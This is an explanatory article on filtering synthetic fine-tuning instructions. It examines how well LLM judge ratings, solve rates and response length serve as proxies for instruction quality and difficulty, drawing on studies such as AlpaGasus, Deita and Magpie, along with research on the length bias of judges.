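# Judging the quality and difficulty of synthetic instructions: language-model ratings and response length as proxies

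## What do quality, difficulty and length mean for a synthetic instruction?

A language model trained only to continue text is not very good at doing what a user asks. Developers fix this with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to reproduce good responses to example instructions (or prompts). People once wrote most of these instructions, but language models now write a large share. An instruction is synthetic if a model wrote all or part of it.

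A language model can generate a million prompts, but some will be muddled, trivial or impossible to answer, and there are too many for people to read. Developers therefore sort them automatically, and two easily obtained measures are common. One is a rating from another language model, called a judge. The other is the length of the response to an instruction, on the theory that harder prompts need longer reasoning. Both are proxies for properties that are hard to measure directly. How well they work depends on which properties they are meant to represent, and "quality" and "difficulty" can each mean several things.

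### One instruction, from start to finish

Take a puzzle made up for the purpose:

> A building has 36 rooms in a six-by-six grid, with a door between every two rooms that share a wall. A guard starts in one corner room, finishes in the diagonally opposite corner room, and never enters a room twice. What is the largest number of rooms the guard can visit?

A model might produce such a question in more than one way. In *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), the model receives two existing questions as inspiration, writes a new one of comparable difficulty and then solves it, and its solution serves as the answer key. *FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) instead starts from real people's queries and turns them into about 18 million fill-in-the-blank templates. A small model then fills the blanks with material from web documents, which yields more than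 a billion pairs of instructions and answers.

Next, a teacher model writes the response that the trained model will imitate. For a puzzle, the teacher is usually a reasoning model, which writes out its working (a reasoning trace, or chain of thought) before the final answer. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) used DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, as the teacher in most of its experiments.

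Patel and Callison-Burch's team then filtered the pairs with a small judge model, keeping those it scored 4 or more on a scale of 1 to 5. Yu and colleagues had a model answer each question several times and threw the question out if the most common answer differed from the answer key. The guard puzzle could fail that test even though nothing is wrong with it. The right answer is 35, but if the model gives the tempting answer of 36 most of the time, the puzzle is thrown out. Yu and colleagues accept that a mismatch may mean either a bad key or a question that is too hard.

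Whatever survives goes to the student, the model in training. Given an instruction *x* and a stored response made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on (a token is a word or a piece of one), training lowers the sum

$$-\sum_{t} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is the standard objective, as *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) sets it out. In words: make each token of the teacher's response more probable, given the instruction and the tokens before it. Nothing in the formula checks whether the response is right. The student learns the teacher's mistakes along with everything else.

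### Quality

*Unleashing the Power of Data Tsunami*, a survey of data selection by Qin, Yang and colleagues (2024), defines a high-quality example as one whose instruction is clear and explicit and whose response is correct, coherent and to the point. It treats an example's effect on the trained model separately, under the name "importance". A plainer name is "training value", meaning how much the model improves from training on the example.

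A second invented prompt shows how these come apart:

> A freight train leaves Lyon at 8:00. An express leaves on the same line at 9:00, travelling at 120 kilometres an hour. At what time does the express catch up with the freight train?

The question reads well, but nobody can answer it because the freight train's speed is missing. It is defective as an instruction, yet it still has a good response, which is to point out the gap. The pair might be well worth training on. *It's All Training* (2026), a corpus of synthetic text built from Wikipedia articles, deliberately includes questions that call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge in 20% of the rows of its main question-answering part. Its developers reasoned that a student model that only sees questions with confident answers will learn to answer everything confidently.

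Synthetic problems with more reliable answers are not always better training data, either. *FLAMES* (Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways of filtering 150,000 synthetic maths problems, each of which a model had solved three times. The strictest filter kept only the 45,000 problems on which all three answers agreed. A student model trained on those averaged 69.7% on two maths benchmarks, while one trained on all 150,000, using the first solution to each without checking it, averaged 73.0%. When the unfiltered set was also cut to 45,000, the average fell to 69.6%. Filtering therefore gave no measurable benefit at equal size, and losing the other problems lowered the score by about three points. The researchers note that such filters can remove legitimate problems, especially hard ones.

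Guha and colleagues judge a dataset by how good a model it produces, rather than by its intrinsic quality. They test this by training the same student on 31,600 examples from each candidate recipe. This has the advantage of measuring what developers want. They also found that QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1, despite scoring lower on the target benchmarks.

The drawback is that an example's training value also depends on the student model, the rest of the dataset and any later training. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) found, with one small model and one set of school maths problems, that accuracy after fine-tuning gave essentially no indication of accuracy after later reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on questions and is rewarded for right answers. The experiment is narrow, but it is a reason to be cautious about calling a dataset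 "better" without saying for what purpose.

### Difficulty

The most familiar meaning of difficulty is how hard something is for people, which exam results measure well. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) uses problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, with difficulty scores derived from secondary-school students' results. The scoring method works a bit like chess ratings, with questions and students in place of players.

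For a model, the usual measure is the solve rate: the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. If a model makes *K* attempts at a question whose answer is *y*\*, and attempt *k* ends in answer *a*ₖ, then

$$\text{solve rate} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_k = y^*],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Repeated attempts differ because models pick their words partly at random. A low solve rate means a hard question, though how hard also depends on the rules. A question with a solve rate of 20% defeats the model four times in five on a single try, yet five independent tries will include at least one right answer about two times in three.

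These two kinds of difficulty only partly overlap. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word-puzzle items that all three human judgments had got wrong. Conversely, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models missed words such as "data", "toon" and "papa" more than 92% of the time in word puzzles, although people found them easily.

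Difficulty also varies from one model to another. *InfoSynth* (2026) compares pass rates on five synthetic coding datasets. KodCode was the easiest of the five for OpenAI's o4-mini, which passed 75% of it, but Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed only 53%, its second-worst result. The differences have limits, as all four models in the comparison scored lowest on the same dataset. Models are trained on different data and tasks, so they fail on different problems. Difficulty can also change with a single model's settings. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses a decade of mathematics questions from Korea's university entrance exam, found that giving a model more room to reason changed which questions it got right as well as how many. A solve rate therefore means little without the model, its settings and the date, since next year's model may solve the whole set easily.

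Pooling several models can reduce the problem. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, define difficulty as the share of eight models that get a question wrong. They note that the number still depends on which eight models are used.

There is also a sense of "difficult" that concerns the task more than the solver: how many steps it takes at the least. Synthetic data recipes often aim for this. A prompt in *Towards Active Synthetic Data Generation for Finetuning Language Models* (2025) asks a model to make a school maths problem "a bit harder" by adding one to three operations, while lengthening the text by only 10 to 20 words. More steps give more chances to slip. But many steps need not add up to a hard problem, and the third invented prompt is a case in point:

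> List fifty countries with their capitals.

Any response must be long, because fifty items take fifty entries, but hardly any of the entries calls for thought. The guard puzzle has a short solution that is hard to find. If the rooms are coloured like a chessboard, every door leads to a room of the other colour. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the route must contain an odd number of rooms, which rules out 36. A route through 35 is then easy to draw. This solution takes four sentences, but someone who doesn't think of the colouring could spend hours sketching routes.

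### Three lengths that get mixed up

The length of the instruction is the easiest property to measure and the least interesting. The guard puzzle could be twice as long without being any harder. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the word count of a competition problem is only weakly related to its difficulty for students. But in *Too long; didn't solve* (2026), models tended to fail more often on problems with longer statements, and also on those with longer worked reference solutions.

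The length of the stored training response describes the text the student will imitate, and many things besides difficulty can determine it. FineInstructions required at least 80% of each answer to be copied from the source document, so an answer's length mostly reflects how much usable text the document contained. The reasoning traces in *It's All Training* use special symbols to express a reasoning step in one or two tokens, where plain English would take a dozen or more.

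The theory about hard prompts concerns the length of the response from a reference model, a model that answers the question so that someone can measure its response. This length includes any reasoning trace. For the guard puzzle, the final answer is a two-digit number, but the trace before it may run to thousands of tokens.

Using the teacher as the reference model is convenient and takes little extra compute. But a developer who then keeps the questions with the longest teacher responses is both selecting particular questions and training the student to imitate long responses. If the student improves, either could be the reason.

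### How the measures rank the three prompts

The figures below are invented but plausible. "Chat model" means one that answers without a long trace, and the solve rate is for a small model.

| Prompt | Judge's quality rating (1–5) | Response length, chat model | Response length, reasoning model | Solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifty capitals | 4 | 400 tokens | 900 tokens | 90% |
| Guard puzzle | 5 | 250 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 15% |
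| Two trains | 4 | 200 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 0% |

The chat model's response length wrongly ranks the list of capitals as the hardest of the three. The reasoning model's response length correctly ranks the puzzle above the capitals, but it ranks the broken train problem above both, as does the solve rate. The model that wrote the train problem will have supplied some answer, say 11:00, but nothing in the problem supports it, so almost no attempt will match. Neither measure distinguishes an impossible question from a very hard one. The judge's rating of 4 for the train problem is based on the assumption that the judge missed the gap in the problem. A judge that detected the gap might give a 1, and its rating would then be the only measure in the table to reveal the fault.

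The length of the response to the broken question is the most realistic of those numbers. In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) removed one necessary fact from each of several hundred school maths problems. DeepSeek-R1's average response grew from 1,226 tokens to 3,246, while that of GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, hardly changed (212 and 202). *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder effect across newer models. The reasoning models wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and probably more, while human participants took about the same time on both.

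### What a weak correlation is good for

A correlation coefficient measures how far two orderings of the same items agree. A value of 1 means they match exactly, 0 means there is no overall tendency either way, and −1 means one reverses the other. Spearman's version, common in this field, uses only the ranks, so the size of the gaps between scores doesn't affect it.

In Lugoloobi and colleagues' data, the word count of a competition problem correlates at 0.15 with its difficulty for students. Bao and colleagues found that the error rate of eight models correlates with human difficulty at 0.35 on one set of maths problems and 0.54 on another. When they split the models into two groups of four, the groups' difficulty rankings correlated with each other at 0.52 on the first set and 0.85 on the second.

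A proxy that correlates at 0.35 with difficulty is poor for judging a single prompt but can be useful for selecting from a large set. Suppose the proxy and difficulty both follow a bell curve, and a developer keeps the 100,000 highest-scoring prompts out of a million. Roughly three quarters of those kept will be harder than the median prompt, compared with half of a random sample. If the proxy takes almost no time or money to compute, that improvement makes it worth using.

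The calculation works only if the proxy's errors are roughly random, and the train problem suggests they may not be. Suppose 2% of the million prompts are unanswerable, and a reasoning model writes such long responses to them that they all land in the top tenth. Then 20,000 of the 100,000 prompts kept are unanswerable, so filtering has raised their share from 2% to 20%.

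## Does filtering data by a language model's ratings help?

Filtering by ratings often helps, but less than the first results suggested, and the measured benefit depends on what the filtered model is compared with. Suppose a developer trains a model on the 10,000 best-rated examples out of 50,000. Comparing it with a model trained on all 50,000 shows whether the smaller set can replace the full one. To find out whether the ratings themselves helped, the developer needs to compare it with a model trained on 10,000 random examples, since a random sample saves just as much training time. The results also depend on how the trained models are tested. Most of this research uses another language model as the judge, and it may favor the same qualities as the one that rated the data.

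### Keeping the top-rated sixth

Several later filters build on *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), which filtered the 52,002 training examples of Alpaca, an early open chat model from Stanford. An OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, wrote the responses in these examples, and some are plainly bad. The response to a request for a company logo is a placeholder meaning "no output". The response to a question about whether a banana is an animal or a vegetable is "Animal: No, it's a vegetable."

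Chen and colleagues used a short prompt to have ChatGPT rate the "accuracy" of the response in every example from 0 to 5, with the score on the first line and an explanation below. Because the model writes the score first, the explanation can't inform it. They kept the 9,229 examples (about 18%) that scored 4.5 or more.

In the published examples, ChatGPT gave a 5 to "Good luck" as a translation of "Bonne chance". It also gave a 5 to "Keeps doctor away" as the end of the proverb about an apple a day, although a word is missing. But its ratings did not reflect accuracy alone. One example from Dolly, a human-written dataset that the team also filtered, has an instruction to name at least seven crops grown in California. The response lists seven, and ChatGPT called it accurate but gave it a 4 because the list could have been more comprehensive. A cut-off of 4.5 excludes that example.

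The team then trained LLaMA, an open model from Meta, on the 9,229 examples, with the same settings used for Alpaca. GPT-4 compared the filtered model's responses with Alpaca's on 730 instructions from four test sets. It saw each pair in both orders, since judges tend to favour one position. The filtered model won on all four sets, at both 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. It also beat a model trained on 9,000 random examples from the same data, so the ratings were informative. Results were similar with Claude 2 as the judge, and the filtered model beat Alpaca on three of the four test sets.

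Human readers also tended to prefer the model trained on filtered data. Three people compared its responses to 160 prompts with those of the model trained on the full dataset, both with 13 billion parameters. By majority vote, the filtered model won on 63 prompts, tied on 64 and lost on 33. The readers did not judge the model trained on a random subset, so the evidence that selecting data by ratings works better than selecting it at random comes from GPT-4's evaluations and from benchmarks.

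The effects are smaller on benchmarks with fixed answers, which need no judge. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. At 7 billion parameters, the filtered model scored 38.78 on it, the random-subset model 36.93 and the full-data model 40.86. The order was the same at 13 billion (46.12, 44.98 and 47.89). Filtering by ratings therefore beat random selection, but discarding four fifths of the data still lowered the score by about two points. On each of three other benchmarks, the filtered model led the full-data model by less than a point. One of these, HumanEval, has 164 programming problems, and the smaller filtered model's lead over the random-subset model there is a single problem.

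Filtering made training only slightly cheaper in dollars. The smaller model cost $4.78 to train instead of $27.31, not counting the cost of the 52,002 ratings.

### Why separate scores bunch together

Chen and colleagues also tried a lower cut-off of 4.0, which kept about 39,000 examples but lost most of the advantage over the full dataset. ChatGPT's scores moved in half-point steps, so the roughly 30,000 examples between the two cut-offs, more than half the dataset, must all have received exactly 4.0. A developer who wanted, say, 20,000 examples could not have used the scores to choose among them.

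*What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) links this bunching of ratings to rating one example at a time. ChatGPT gave the instruction "Create a birthday wish for someone who loves animals" 8 out of 10 for complexity when rating it alone. Three increasingly elaborate rewrites got 8, 7 and 8. When ChatGPT rated the four versions side by side, it gave them 1, 2, 4 and 6. Without other instructions for comparison, ChatGPT seems to default to a high score.

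Liu and colleagues turned this into a method, and called the resulting models Deita:

1. Take 2,000 examples from the Alpaca data.
2. Have ChatGPT rewrite each instruction five times, making it more complex each time by adding a constraint, asking for more depth, replacing general concepts with specific ones or requiring more reasoning steps.
3. Put all six versions in one prompt, and have ChatGPT rank and score them.
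4. Train a small model to predict these scores from the instruction alone, so that it can score hundreds of thousands of instructions cheaply.

A second small model learned to score response quality in the same way, using six versions of a response that ChatGPT had been prompted to make more helpful, relevant, deep, creative and detailed.

Ranking spreads the scores out, but it is less clear that they measure the right thing. In the birthday example, the version that scored 4 differs from the one that scored 2 mainly in its vocabulary, with "dogs, cats, birds" replaced by "canines, felines, avians". This makes it wordier but no harder. In one of the quality examples, the instruction asks for three new lines for a poem, and the top-scoring response has about nine. The six versions come from a process that adds material at every step, so a scorer trained on them may learn to give higher scores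 to added material.

The team built two pools of existing examples to find out which measures pick useful training data. The stronger pool had about 300,000 examples from datasets used to train the best open chat models of the time. The weaker one had 100,000 from Alpaca, Dolly and two other sources. The team selected 6,000 examples by each measure, trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them and tested it on MT-Bench. This test has 80 two-part questions, and GPT-4 marks the responses out of 10.

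The measures of an instruction's complexity gave these scores:

| Selection by | Candidates | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | whole pool | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Instruction length | whole pool | 5.89 | 4.00 |
| Perplexity of the response | whole pool | 4.06 | 1.89 |
| IFD (based on the model's loss on the response) | whole pool | 5.91 | 2.46 |
| Number of topic and intention tags | whole pool | 6.18 | 4.98 |
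| ChatGPT's direct complexity rating | 50,000 | 5.16 | 4.87 |
| Size of a parse tree written by ChatGPT | 50,000 | 5.65 | 4.82 |
| Trained complexity scorer | 50,000 | 5.73 | 5.29 |
| Trained complexity scorer | whole pool | 6.27 | 5.57 |

Perplexity measures how improbable the untrained model finds the response, and loss is a closely related quantity.

The measures of quality gave these:

| Selection by | Candidates | Stronger pool | Weaker pool |
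|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | whole pool | 5.84 | 4.93 |
| Response length | whole pool | 5.94 | 5.65 |
| ChatGPT's direct accuracy rating | 50,000 | 5.61 | 4.44 |
| Trained quality scorer | 50,000 | 5.85 | 5.29 |
| Trained quality scorer | whole pool | 6.19 | 5.67 |

The direct accuracy rating is the AlpaGasus method, and here it did worse than choosing at random. Liu and colleagues could only afford to have ChatGPT rate 50,000 examples from each pool, which puts the method at a disadvantage against the trained scorers. The smaller pool could also shrink a gain over random choice, but it can't explain a loss, because picking 6,000 at random from 50,000 random examples is the same as picking 6,000 at random from the whole pool.

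Pool size matters a good deal for the trained scorers. With 50,000 candidates from the stronger pool, the quality scorer did about as well as random selection (5.85 against 5.84), and the complexity scorer did slightly worse. The gains appeared when the scorers picked the top 2% of 300,000 candidates.

On the weaker pool, sorting by response length, which takes no model, scored 5.65, against 5.67 for the trained quality scorer. The marking scheme is too coarse for that difference to be meaningful. On the stronger pool, the trained scorer led by a quarter of a point.

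The composition of the weaker pool may explain much of this. Nearly a quarter of it comes from FLAN, a collection of conventional language tasks in which long passages of text often get answers of a few words. A model that learns to answer this briefly will do badly on MT-Bench even if its answers are good. Short answers can be accurate, so filtering by accuracy ratings would not remove them for being short. Choosing the longest instructions does not exclude them either, and that rule scored only 4.00. Choosing the longest responses would remove nearly all of them. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they found that high-perplexity examples, which produced the worst models, usually had very short responses.

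MT-Bench is scored by a judge, and judges tend to favour longer responses. A selection rule that lengthens a model's responses could therefore raise its score without making the model more useful. Two other results suggest that this bias doesn't explain all of the benefit. For the final Deita models, the team multiplied the two scorers' scores, sorted the pool by the product and skipped examples too similar to ones already chosen. Readers compared a model trained on 6,000 of these examples with one trained on 6,000 random ones. They preferred the first on 34% of prompts and the second on 23%, with no clear preference on the rest. With 10,000 selected examples, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA averaged 64.27 on four multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 60.14 when the examples were chosen at random. However, most of that difference came from a 13-point gain on MMLU, and the MMLU gain was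 0.1 when the team repeated the experiment with LLaMA-2.

### Separate labels for quality and difficulty

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) has the judge label each instruction separately for quality and difficulty, rather than rate the accuracy of the response.

Xu and colleagues had chat models write the instructions. A chat model's training data marks where the user's turn begins and ends, so a model given only the marker that opens the user's turn will write a plausible user message. They then fed each message back to the model in the normal way and recorded the response. They collected 3 million instruction-response pairs from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 1 million from the 70-billion-parameter version.

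The smaller of the two models then acted as the judge. It rated each instruction's quality on a five-level scale from "very poor" to "excellent", based on how clear, specific and coherent the instruction was. It also rated difficulty from "very easy" to "very hard", but first had to write down what the user wanted and what a model would need to know to solve the task. This fits Xu and colleagues' definition of difficulty as the level of knowledge a task requires.

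That definition leaves out much of what makes a question hard. By this standard, the puzzle about the guard and the 36 rooms is easy because it needs no knowledge beyond odd and even numbers. A question about the boiling point of an obscure solvent counts as hard, although reasoning won't help a model that doesn't know the answer. The labels also depend on the judge. When Xu and colleagues had a model from a different family, Qwen2-7B-Instruct, relabel the data generated by the smaller Llama, it rated the same instructions as both better and harder. A rule such as "keep everything labelled good or above" can therefore keep different instructions depending on the judge.

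Besides filtering by these labels, Xu and colleagues removed repeated instructions and discarded poor responses using a reward model, which gives each response a numerical score meant to predict human preference. Although the dataset has a reputation for quality filtering, the last step was to sort the remaining examples by response length and keep the 300,000 longest.

They tested the result by training the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on it. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a GPT-4 judge prefers the trained model's response to GPT-4 Turbo's, and its length-controlled version corrects for differences in response length. Arena-Hard is a similar test with harder prompts. All figures are percentages.

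| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B model's data, 300,000 unfiltered | 22.19 | 21.65 | 15.9 |
| 70B model's data, 1 million unfiltered | 23.93 | 24.16 | 16.7 |
| 70B model's data, 300,000 filtered | 29.47 | 25.08 | 18.9 |
| 8B model's data, 300,000 unfiltered | 21.65 | 21.99 | 15.8 |
| 8B model's data, 300,000 filtered | 23.99 | 22.66 | 14.9 |

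For the larger model's data, the filtered set beat an unfiltered set of equal size on every measure, and also beat the full set of one million. But correcting for length reduces the 7.3-point gain on AlpacaEval 2 to 3.4. For the smaller model's data, the corrected gain is 0.7 points, within the margin of error, and the Arena-Hard score fell. The filter for the smaller model's data was also stricter, requiring at least "good" quality and at least "medium" difficulty, while the filter for the larger model's data required only "average" quality and ignored difficulty.

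Xu and colleagues tried several other filters on the larger model's data, and two comparisons help to separate the effect of the ratings from that of length. One filter required "good" quality and at least "easy" difficulty, which left 338,000 examples. Dropping the 38,000 with the shortest responses barely changed the length-controlled score (24.85 before, 25.15 after). The looser filter in the table lets more examples through, so its 300,000 longest responses are longer than the 300,000 left by the stricter one. It scored three points higher on plain AlpacaEval 2 (29.47 against 26.50) but almost the same with the length correction (25.08 against 25.15). On this evidence, requiring "good" instead of "average" instructions had no measurable benefit, and the three extra points came from length.

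### What happens to the mix of topics

A single cut-off applied to a whole dataset will remove a larger share of some topics than of others. AlpaGasus's filter removed 82% of all examples but 88% of those that mentioned one of four programming languages, leaving 85 of 718. Chen and colleagues say this is why the model trained on the filtered data had no advantage on coding instructions.

*When Data Is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with much larger datasets and a stronger judge. It studies preference data, in which each instruction has two responses, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Djuhera and colleagues applied the Magpie labels to five public preference datasets, using the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 as the judge, and scored both responses in every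 pair with a reward model. In four of the five datasets, the reward model scored the rejected response higher in 20–30% of pairs.

Their first recipe kept pairs with a "good" or "excellent" instruction, a difficulty above "very easy", and a chosen response that outscored the rejected one and was not among the lowest-scoring. This left 170,000 pairs, 37% fewer than in TuluDPO, the best of the original datasets. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model on each dataset and tested them on 14 benchmarks. The Llama model averaged 54.16 with the filtered data and 53.96 with TuluDPO, and the Qwen model averaged 60.48 and 59.56, respectively.

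Despite these small average gains, both models got worse at coding and at IFEval, which tests whether a response obeys explicit instructions. Compared with TuluDPO, the share of information-seeking prompts had fallen by about 20 percentage points and the share of reasoning prompts by 13. Djuhera and colleagues then relaxed the filter. They put back 17,000 maths and coding pairs, checking only that the chosen response outscored the rejected one. They also added 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose instructions the judge had rated "average" but whose responses had high reward scores. The models' average scores rose to 56.04 and 62.05, and both now beat TuluDPO on coding and IFEval as well.

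The improvement may come partly from the 20,000 extra pairs as well as from the better balance, but it is still evidence against the idea that examples labeled "average" aren't worth training on. Instructions with better labels generally had responses with higher reward scores, but among the coding pairs, responses to "very poor" instructions scored unusually well. Many of those instructions were contradictory or left out necessary information, yet the responses contained working code based on reasonable assumptions. Like the example of the two trains from Lyon, these pairs show that a faulty instruction can have a response worth imitating.

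### Judging an instruction by its responses

A judge that reads only the instruction has to predict how models will handle it. The alternative is to have a model attempt it. Yu and colleagues do this for open-ended instructions, which have no answer key, using Rejecting Instruction Preferences (RIP), a method some of the same researchers introduced earlier in 2025.

For an instruction *x*, a model writes *K* responses, *y*₁ to *y*ₖ, and a reward model *R* scores each of them. The instruction's own score is the lowest:

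$$s(x) = \min_{1 \le k \le K} R(x, y_k).$$

Taking the minimum makes sense if a bad instruction leads to erratic responses. A clear instruction should get a decent response every time, while a muddled one will get some good responses and some useless ones, and an average could hide the useless ones. But a hard instruction can also get an occasional bad response, so the method may remove difficult instructions along with defective ones.

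This score does not include response length, but length can still affect it if the reward model favours long responses. Yu and colleagues account for length later, when they choose which of the responses to train on. Their synthetic instructions tend to be complex and draw long responses, so they were concerned that training would make the model's responses longer and longer. They therefore combined the reward score with a length term that favours the shorter of two similarly scored responses.

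The original RIP method applies one cut-off to the whole dataset. Yu and colleagues noticed that reward scores vary by topic, so a single cut-off would have changed the mix of topics. Instead, they generated 32 synthetic instructions from each pair of example prompts and kept the one with the highest RIP score. Both examples came from the same category, such as storytelling or programming, so the 32 instructions were usually on similar subjects.

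Newer evidence suggests that reward scores are hard to compare across instructions. *Poolwise* (2026), a study of using reward models to choose among prompts, split a set of prompts at the median length. The models' scores differed between responses to longer and shorter prompts, and substantial differences remained when the researchers paired every response with the same generic prompt. On the single-turn prompts, human ratings of helpfulness were about the same for both halves.

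RIP's benefit depended on how good the instructions already were. Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on preference pairs and averaged its scores on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, each with two judges. With instructions from real users, filtering raised the average from 46.8 to 50.7. With simple synthetic instructions, it rose from 47.4 to 49.1. With synthetic instructions from a model that had first planned them step by step, the average rose only from 53.9 to 54.7, and the Arena-Hard scores fell by 1.8 points with one judge and 0.9 with the other. Without filtering, training on the planned instructions gave an average 6.5 points higher than training on the simple ones, a far larger gain than filtering produced for either synthetic set.

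The same team also tried RIP on reasoning questions, training a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning. Using all 5,000 of their planned questions gave an average of 53.0% on four maths and science benchmarks. RIP cut the set to 2,419 questions and raised the average to 56.2%. Filtering instead by comparing the model's most common answer with the answer key left 2,926 questions and gave an average of 57.2%. So for questions with checkable answers, comparing answers with the key was a better filter than using a reward model's scores.

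This appears to contradict Seegmiller and colleagues, who found no benefit from filtering synthetic maths problems by agreement. The type of training may explain the difference. Their student model learned by imitating complete solutions, and a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many useful steps. Reinforcement learning rewards attempts that match the answer key, so a wrong key penalises correct answers.

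### Removing the worst instead of picking the best

AlpaGasus discarded 82% of its data, but some recent pipelines use a judge only to remove obvious failures. One example is *LuxIT* (Valline, Lothritz and colleagues, 2025), a dataset for teaching models Luxembourgish. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 245,624 pairs of instructions and responses based on Luxembourgish news stories and Wikipedia articles. GPT-5-mini then rated each pair from 1 to 3 on language quality, factual accuracy, instruction following and helpfulness. Pairs that scored 1 on any of these were removed, which left 92.6% of the original pairs.

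Valline and colleagues also had three native speakers rate 100 of the pairs on the same scale. By majority vote, the human ratings would have kept only 69 of them. The team measured agreement between the judge and the human majority with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance:

| Criterion | Same score | Cohen's kappa | Human mean | Judge mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
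| Language quality | 57% | 0.121 | 2.24 | 2.19 |
| Factual accuracy | 45% | −0.058 | 2.84 | 2.40 |
| Following the instruction | 83% | 0.224 | 2.93 | 2.80 |
| Helpfulness | 51% | 0.076 | 2.29 | 2.74 |

These figures are poor, but not only because of the judge's ratings. Kappa tends to be low when nearly all the scores are the same, as the human scores for accuracy were. The three speakers also didn't agree much with each other, and their agreement on factual accuracy was slightly below chance. Nobody could consult the source article, so they had to assess facts from memory or plausibility.

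Fine-tuning on the filtered data improved 12 of 14 small models on Luxembourgish language exams, and the average gain across all 14 was 5.4 percentage points. This shows that the dataset is useful, but not whether filtering helped, because the fine-tuned models were compared with the same models before fine-tuning and not with models trained on the unfiltered pairs. The filter removed only 7% of the data, so it probably did not make a large difference. It is also unclear whether it removed the right pairs, since 11,745 of the 18,117 rejected pairs scored 1 for factual accuracy, the criterion on which the judge and the native speakers agreed least.

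## How much do a judge's ratings reward length?

A judge has a length bias if it rates longer responses higher even when they are no better. The condition matters because longer responses often are better. A recipe with all its steps deserves a higher rating than one that stops halfway, so a judge that usually picks the longer response isn't necessarily biased. To measure the bias, researchers need some way of separating length from quality. (Judges may also rate long questions as hard, but that is a different problem.)

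In 2023, Zheng and colleagues described judges' preference for longer answers in the paper that introduced MT-Bench, and Singhal and colleagues reported the same preference in reward models. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, showed how much a model could gain from this preference. They asked a preview version of GPT-4 to be either as concise or as detailed as possible, and a GPT-4 judge compared the results with the same model's ordinary responses. The concise responses won 22.9% of the time and the detailed ones 64.3%.

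### Padding a response

The most direct test is to pad a response with words that add nothing and see whether the judge prefers the padded version. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) did this with 50 pairs of responses. The padded version was about 2.8 times as long but had the same content, so the right verdict was always a tie. Each judge's score is the share of pairs in which it preferred the longer version minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one. A score of 1 means it always chose the longer version, and 0 means it had no overall preference.

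Llama 3.3 70B scored +0.44, Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12. In 50 pairs, −0.12 is a margin of only six pairs, which is weak evidence that Claude prefers concise answers. Soumik also tried 25 pairs in which the shorter response was a truncated version of a complete one. All five judges preferred the complete response in at least 88% of these, so missing content did affect Claude's and GPT-4o's ratings.

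In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) ran a larger padding test on newer judges. They used 500 maths and science questions from an earlier benchmark, CALM. Each question has two responses that reach the right answer, one clearer and more coherent than the other. CALM pads only the worse response. This detects judges that favour padding, but a judge that penalises it will just seem accurate. Lukassen and colleagues therefore padded the better response as well.

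All five 2026 judges the researchers tested (Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) were less likely to choose the better response when it was padded. The researchers counted this as a bias only if they were confident that padding had changed more than 5 verdicts in 100, not counting those that change when the same prompt is sent again. GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older judge they also tested, favored padded responses.

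So the bias has reversed on this test, although it's debatable whether the new behaviour is a bias. The better response was better only because it was clearer, and padding makes a response less clear, so a judge that now prefers the other response may well be right. One padded solution, for example, works out that a pen costs one dollar and then adds, "Thus, it can be firmly concluded that the pen costs exactly $1."

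### Responses that people have compared

Few real responses contain such obvious filler. Another approach is to check whether judges pick the longer of two ordinary responses more often than people do. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Annotators and twelve judges compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality.

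On average, people preferred the longer response 60.2% of the time and the judges 64.9%. Ten of the twelve judges preferred it more often than people did. GPT-4o-mini had the largest gap, at 11.3 percentage points, and GPT-5's was 3.7 points. For overall quality, the judges favored the longer response no more often than people did when the two lengths differed by less than a quarter. When one response was at least twice as long, the judges favored the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did.

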